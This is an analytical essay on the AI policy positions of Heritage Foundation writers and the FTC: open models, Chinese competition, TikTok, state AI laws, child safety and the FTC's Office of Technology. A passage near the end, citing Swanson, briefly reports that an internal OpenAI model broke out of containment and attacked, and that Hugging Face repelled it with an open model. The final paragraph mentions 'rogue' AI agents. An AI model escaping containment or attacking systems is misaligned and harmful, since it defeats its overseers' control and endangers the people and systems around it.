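China now makes the best open models. The investment firm a16z, which has a stake in the matter, says that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and that Chinese open models accounted for as much as 30 percent of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025. At Heritage, Swanson (2026), in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, used two new Chinese open models to argue against American fears of AI.

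Denton warned in May 2024 that America might cede leadership "to nations that embrace the power of open collaboration". That has happened with open models, but he expected regulation to cause it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and no federal law stopped anyone from publishing weights, yet the leading American companies still kept their best models closed. Money is a likelier explanation. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) reports that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4 percent of the revenue. The figures come from a study by Mozilla, which favors open models and where Krikorian is chief technology officer. They support Denton's claim that open models are useful to many people, but they also suggest why so few American companies want to pay to develop them.

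His "death sentence" has not come to pass either. The gap has narrowed, but the strongest models are still American and closed.

China's success also undermines the idea that openness is a distinctively American value, because the party censors what its citizens read yet encourages its companies to release their model weights for free. This makes Frederick and Denton's worry about whose models the world adopts more pressing, since a censored model may carry its omissions to users abroad. Those users can retrain it, though, as the Chinese researchers did with Llama.

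In July 2026 a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that makes many of the same arguments as Denton. The companies ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models, arguing that these models strengthen competition, let outsiders find vulnerabilities and extend American leadership. They are franker than Denton was about the risks, conceding that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably strong models.

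Krikorian first counted 35 companies behind the letter, and the list has since grown to more than 200. It includes OpenAI and four of the five companies Denton classed as Big Tech (Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, but not Apple). Denton had written of the "fervor" with which tech giants were moving to regulate open-source AI. Supporting the letter is easy for these companies because it doesn't require anyone to release anything, and several of them rent out the computers on which customers run open models. Still, their support is poor evidence for a Big Tech campaign against openness.

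The newest dispute is about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In September 2026 US agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Mahmood (2026) had already testified to a House committee on the wider subject in April, in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. The signers of the July letter defended distillation as a common technique and asked for narrow remedies against unlawful uses.

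The accusation partly supports Denton's case, because rivals can learn from a closed model's outputs even when its weights are secret. Nobel and colleagues warn that adversaries can use openness to save years of work and billions of dollars, but distillation offers a similar shortcut without any open release. However, Denton also claimed that the most groundbreaking advances had come from the open ecosystem rather than the giants' proprietary models. If Chinese open models owe much of their strength to closed American ones, those advances passed from proprietary models to open ones.

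### TikTok and WeChat

Denton wanted to keep Chinese apps out of the United States. He called for a ban on TikTok in November 2022, and a month later he wrote that Apple might have to choose between the Chinese app WeChat and Elon Musk's Twitter. In *Tik, Tok* (2024), a Heritage Foundation piece first published in Newsweek, he urged the Senate to pass a bill that would force ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app or shut it down in the United States. He cited access from China to Americans' data, ByteDance's spying on journalists, and accounts run by a Chinese propaganda arm that had targeted candidates in the 2022 midterms. He blamed the delay on Senator Maria Cantwell, whose committee had the bill, and warned that opening the bill to amendments could wreck it.

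Congress passed the measure within days as part of a foreign aid package. The House had first given ByteDance more time to sell, as Cantwell had asked. Biden signed the measure on April 24, 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration worked on a deal. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American business, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 percent.

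The data argument for the TikTok law does not apply to Chinese open models, because an American company can run one on its own computers and send nothing to China, whereas TikTok collects information about its users. But the propaganda argument applies to both Chinese and American open models. In the TikTok essay, Denton warned that China was developing generative AI to manipulate American opinion. Less than three weeks later, he asked Congress to protect open models, which China could use for that purpose.

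## What became of these ideas at Heritage and at the Federal Trade Commission?

Denton's last listed commentary for Heritage came out in June 2024. A month later his director, Kara Frederick, told the National Conservatism Conference in Washington that conservatives must offer their own "affirmative vision for AI", as Pero reported in *Some ‘Affirmative’ Conservative Solutions to Big Tech Dangers* (2024). Frederick wanted American developers to build AI around American values, transparency and self-government. She believed exporting such systems would create a bulwark against Chinese models with socialist values built in.

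Frederick also proposed a digital bill of rights to protect the ability of families and individuals "to process and compute as they see fit". Such a right would fit Denton's case for open models, because a family can run one on its own computer without permission from Google or OpenAI. But Frederick gave a religious reason too, that people are "the image bearers of God" and can bend machines to their will. Denton had based his arguments about AI mainly on competition, free speech and China. Over the next two years, faith and family became much more prominent in Heritage's writing on AI.

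Heritage had also organized Project 2025, a policy plan for the next conservative president. Its contributors suggested ways for antitrust enforcers to advance conservative causes but also questioned whether the FTC should continue to exist, according to the Reuters story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. Those ideas are in tension. Denton had favored strong enforcement in 2022, when he asked conservatives to support more money for antitrust lawsuits. Reuters mentioned the plan as background to his FTC appointment and did not report that he had worked on it.

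### Children and state laws

By May 2025, Heritage had a Center for Technology and the Human Person, with Wesley Hodges as acting director. On Heritage's podcast that month, Hodges attacked Meta over a Wall Street Journal report that its chatbots would have sexual conversations with minors. He called it "ridiculous" to rely on such apps without safeguards.

In *The Architects of Project 2025 Are Suddenly Very Concerned About AI Safety*, an article for the news site Futurism, Harrison Dupré replied that Heritage was itself helping to block safeguards. Heritage Action had endorsed the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending bill, which at that point would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Harrison Dupré added that Project 2025 called for widespread deregulation of AI to keep America ahead of China. Supporting a huge budget bill doesn't prove that Heritage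 wanted every clause in it, but a ten-year ban would have left the protection of children from chatbots largely to Congress, which has been slow to act.

The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. When Washington debated reviving it that December, Dorsey, a visiting researcher at Hodges's center, opposed it. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025) argued that Congress should pass federal standards before it overrides conflicting state laws. Dorsey reasoned that the United States will win the AI race only if people use American AI, that people won't use AI they distrust, and that rules make them trust it more.

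Dorsey's figures are weaker support for this than they seem. Dorsey cites a survey in which 83 percent of people in China saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39 percent of Americans, and attributes the gap to Beijing's power to compel adoption. But the survey measured opinion, and a government can more easily order people to use a product than make them like it. Dorsey also cites KPMG research in which three in four people said they would be more willing to trust AI if assurances such as adequate regulation were in place, but what people say about hypothetical rules is weak evidence of what they would do.

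The argument that Congress should write its own chatbot law before canceling state laws doesn't depend on those numbers. If Congress cancels the state laws first, families lose whatever protection those laws gave them. Dorsey compares this to Section 230, which in Dorsey's view left social media companies unaccountable for the damage they did.

Denton believed Big Tech was covertly behind the state AI bills of 2024, while Dorsey feared that canceling state laws would leave the same companies unchecked. Their positions are closer than they look because they were discussing different kinds of law. Denton objected to duties on whoever builds a powerful model and preferred rules against specific harms. Dorsey's examples are specific harms from chatbots that encourage self-harm, generate sexual content for minors or impersonate real people. But a broad federal override could also cancel laws like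 SB 53, and Dorsey doesn't distinguish the state laws worth keeping from the kind Denton opposed.

In 2026 the center's new director, Bret Swanson, was much less friendly to the states. In their June Backgrounder, Swanson and Richards were thankful that the federal system divides power but warned that "conflicting and ill-considered state laws" would make America lose its lead over its competitors. In July Swanson complained about "thousands of anti-AI bills" and New York's moratorium on data centers. He doesn't explain in either piece whether Congress should set standards before it overrides the states, which was Dorsey's main point. The Backgrounder carries a notice that it doesn't necessarily reflect Heritage's views, so this may be a disagreement between authors more than a change of policy.

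### From Big Tech to "Big AI"

The Backgrounder is the kind of long research paper that Denton never published at Heritage, but it recommends very little. Its stated purpose is to map the landscape, and it warns against acting first and asking questions later. The closest it comes to recommendations is a table that lists opposing views of AI and a "good policy" for each dispute. These policies call for taking the transformation seriously but avoiding hype, making technology serve human dignity, and adopting "balanced, U.S.-sovereign safeguards" instead of global controls. The Backgrounder doesn't specify what those safeguards would be.

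They cover far more topics than Denton does. They quote three popes and discuss jobs, electricity, schooling, gene editing and in vitro fertilization. They call the threats to children the most worrying. On jobs, they admit that conservatives did a poor job of anticipating the harm globalization would do to some workers, and they think a future in which few people need to work would almost certainly be dystopian.

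Swanson and Richards also take AI's potential more seriously than Denton did when he dismissed superintelligence as speculative. They too doubt the most dramatic forecasts, but they expect AI to change the world more than computers, the internet and mobile phones combined, and they acknowledge that people across the political spectrum worry about its safety. Their claim that such worries nearly halted AI under President Biden is weak, because OpenAI released GPT-4, Google released Gemini and Meta released its Llama models in those years.

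On censorship, the paper keeps to the position Frederick set out in 2022. It accuses governments and Big Tech of working together to suppress dissent, and it calls for several competing AIs so that no "woke AI monopoly" can form. It also asks whether conservatives can judge technology honestly instead of lurching between "obsequious cheerleading" and "screeds against 'Big Tech'". Some of Denton's angrier pieces from 2022 arguably fit the second description.

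Among Heritage's later pieces, Swanson's July commentary is the closest to Denton's essays on AI. Swanson warns that safety rules could entrench one or two leading companies and block new competitors, and he calls a partnership between government and "Big AI" the ultimate threat. He argues that competition among open and closed models is often the best regulation. Denton had asked Congress to protect open models, whereas Swanson mostly trusts customers to choose providers that respect their privacy and security.

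Swanson also gives an example of open models helping defenders, which Denton did not have. When an internal OpenAI model broke out of containment, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the Chinese open model GLM 5.2 to repel the model's attack. One incident can't settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers.

Denton, though, wrote mostly about Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whereas Swanson's main target is Anthropic. Swanson counts Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, among the innovators he says safety advocates threaten. He also celebrates the boom in data centers, much of it funded by the companies Denton called Big Tech.

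Swanson's evidence against Anthropic is mixed. The company warned that its Mythos model was dangerous, and the White House then blocked Fable, a version meant to be safer. Anthropic protested. A company that wanted rules to shield it from competitors would hardly want the government to stop its own product. Swanson mentions the protest but gives more weight to an Anthropic advertisement about who will hit the brakes if someone needs to.

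### Denton's appointment to the FTC

In February 2025, soon after Andrew Ferguson became FTC chairman, Denton announced on X his appointment as the agency's chief technologist. He replaced Stephanie Nguyen, who had taken the job in 2022 under Lina Khan, President Biden's FTC chair. The agency first hired a chief technologist during the Obama administration, and in 2023 it put Nguyen in charge of an Office of Technology with its own staff.

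According to the FTC, the office supports investigations, advises staff and commissioners on policy and research, and consults outside experts. Its specialists work in fields such as data security, software engineering and machine learning. The chief technology officer has no vote on the commission, so it is hard to tell from the agency's decisions what any holder of the post contributed.

Reuters and Axios interpreted the choice of Denton a little differently. Reuters noted that Ferguson was worried about Big Tech's dominance but also thought regulators should be wary of impeding American innovation. It also reported that Denton had wanted Congress to pass AI legislation and the United States to do more to set international AI standards. Axios' *Big Tech is "on notice" with FTC's hires* lists Denton among several new officials skeptical of the largest companies and attributes the headline's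 warning to an unnamed source at the commission.

Denton's background was unusual among the people on the same list. Daniel Guarnera, the new head of the Bureau of Competition, had played a key role in the government's case against Google's advertising business. When Denton arrived, the FTC was already pursuing cases against Amazon and Meta and investigating Microsoft.

### The June 2025 workshop

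Denton made his fullest public statement as chief technology officer on June 4, 2025, at an FTC workshop on how large technology companies treat children. Lima-Strong (2025), in *FTC Outlines Focus on Parental Rights at Child Online Safety Workshop*, described the workshop as the agency's first major summit on that subject under Ferguson. Denton shared a panel with Hodges and Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies privacy, and began with the standard disclaimer that his views were his own (transcript of the FTC's *The Attention Economy*, 2025).

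His main subject was targeted advertising. Platforms earn more when they can show each advertisement to the right person. To do that, they need data on how people behave, and they get more of it when people stay longer. Denton thought this explained push notifications, follower counts, endless scrolling and posts that disappear after 24 hours. He described lost sleep and attention problems as harms that the advertising business causes children.

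The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Jones had just described a school math game that keeps asking children to buy a subscription, and the company behind such a game has its own reasons to hold a child's attention. Denton also called the link to behavioral disorders "very obvious", much as he had described the link between devices and depression in 2023. Both times, he offered no study that separated cause from correlation.

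The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get parents' consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Denton said that the law left 13- to 18-year-olds completely uncovered and that they might be the most lucrative age group for the platforms. He urged lawmakers to stop postponing basic protections and said the FTC should hold companies to the promises in their terms of service.

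He then turned to chatbots, saying that Meta put fictional characters in front of its users and that some standalone apps offered children Disney princesses whose conversation turned sexual after five or six messages. He said "we were just blindsided" because nobody had looked ahead and put protections in place. A year earlier he had opposed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes. It would have done nothing about companion chatbots, but his 2025 complaint is a good argument for looking ahead in general. Hodges went further and said he didn't want children using these chatbots at all.

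Denton's view of Europe had also softened, at least on privacy. In May 2024 he had urged the United States not to follow Europe on AI. Now he supported letting young people delete their data when they become adults. He rejected companies' claims that this is technically impossible, saying Europe has "already basically figured this out".

His most practical remarks concerned the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a new law against sharing intimate images without consent, including those made with AI. Platforms must remove such images on request, and the FTC enforces this. Denton said the agency would need separate servers to keep this material away from its other data, and specialized staff who could bear to look at it. He also advised parents to make their children's accounts private and take down old photos. Jones pointed out that this advice has limits because people take many of the pictures at school.

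### His departure and the deleted posts

Denton left the post within the next six months. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025), updated on December 5, lists Ian Mason as acting head of the Office of Technology. Published documents don't show the exact date, the reason or what Denton did next.

In October 2025, WIRED reported that the FTC had deleted several posts on AI from Khan's tenure. One of them, "On Open-Weights Foundation Models", argued for open models, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. The FTC removed it in September. In August, it had removed two posts about how AI can harm consumers. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* reports that Office of Technology staff had helped write one of those two.

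Khan's staff had agreed with Denton on open models, and the agency he joined removed their argument. It is unclear whether he still worked there when it did. He was in office by March 2025, when the FTC took down more than 300 posts, many critical of large technology companies. Neither account connects him with any of the deletions. An unnamed FTC source told WIRED that the removals raised serious concerns under federal records law. Under Khan, the FTC had left up earlier guidance it disagreed with and added warning labels.

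The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of Big Tech, published an article on its website that treated the deletions as proof that the administration wasn't serious about spreading power in AI more widely. A few deleted blog posts are weak evidence for that, since hostility to Khan would explain the deletions at least as well as hostility to open models. As Gizmodo noted, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had encouraged companies to release such models.

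### The FTC's later AI policy

The same plan told the FTC to review past enforcement that might "unduly burden AI innovation", and the agency set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. The FTC had penalized Rytr because customers could use the tool to write fake reviews. Ferguson, then in the minority, had objected that punishing a developer for how others might use a general-purpose tool would chill innovation. Denton made a similar argument about AI models that spring, but Ferguson's dissent came before the two worked together. *No More Rytr’s Block*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, concluded that few of the FTC's earlier AI cases were safe.

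In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on how companies steer the output of their AI systems, a subject close to Denton's complaint about Gemini. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compared the proposal to the agency's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers. If the FTC polices model output, it will face the First Amendment objection that Feeney and Bourne raised against Frederick's program in 2022.

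Ferguson has been tougher about AI that acts on its own. In September he warned companies that the people who operate "rogue" AI are responsible for it (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). Zweifel-Keegan, writing for a privacy professionals' association, recalled the Rytr dissent of two years earlier in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. The two positions can be consistent, because a company that deploys its own AI agent has more control over it than a toolmaker has over its customers. That distinction is harder to apply when a developer sells an agent that then misbehaves in a customer's hands.
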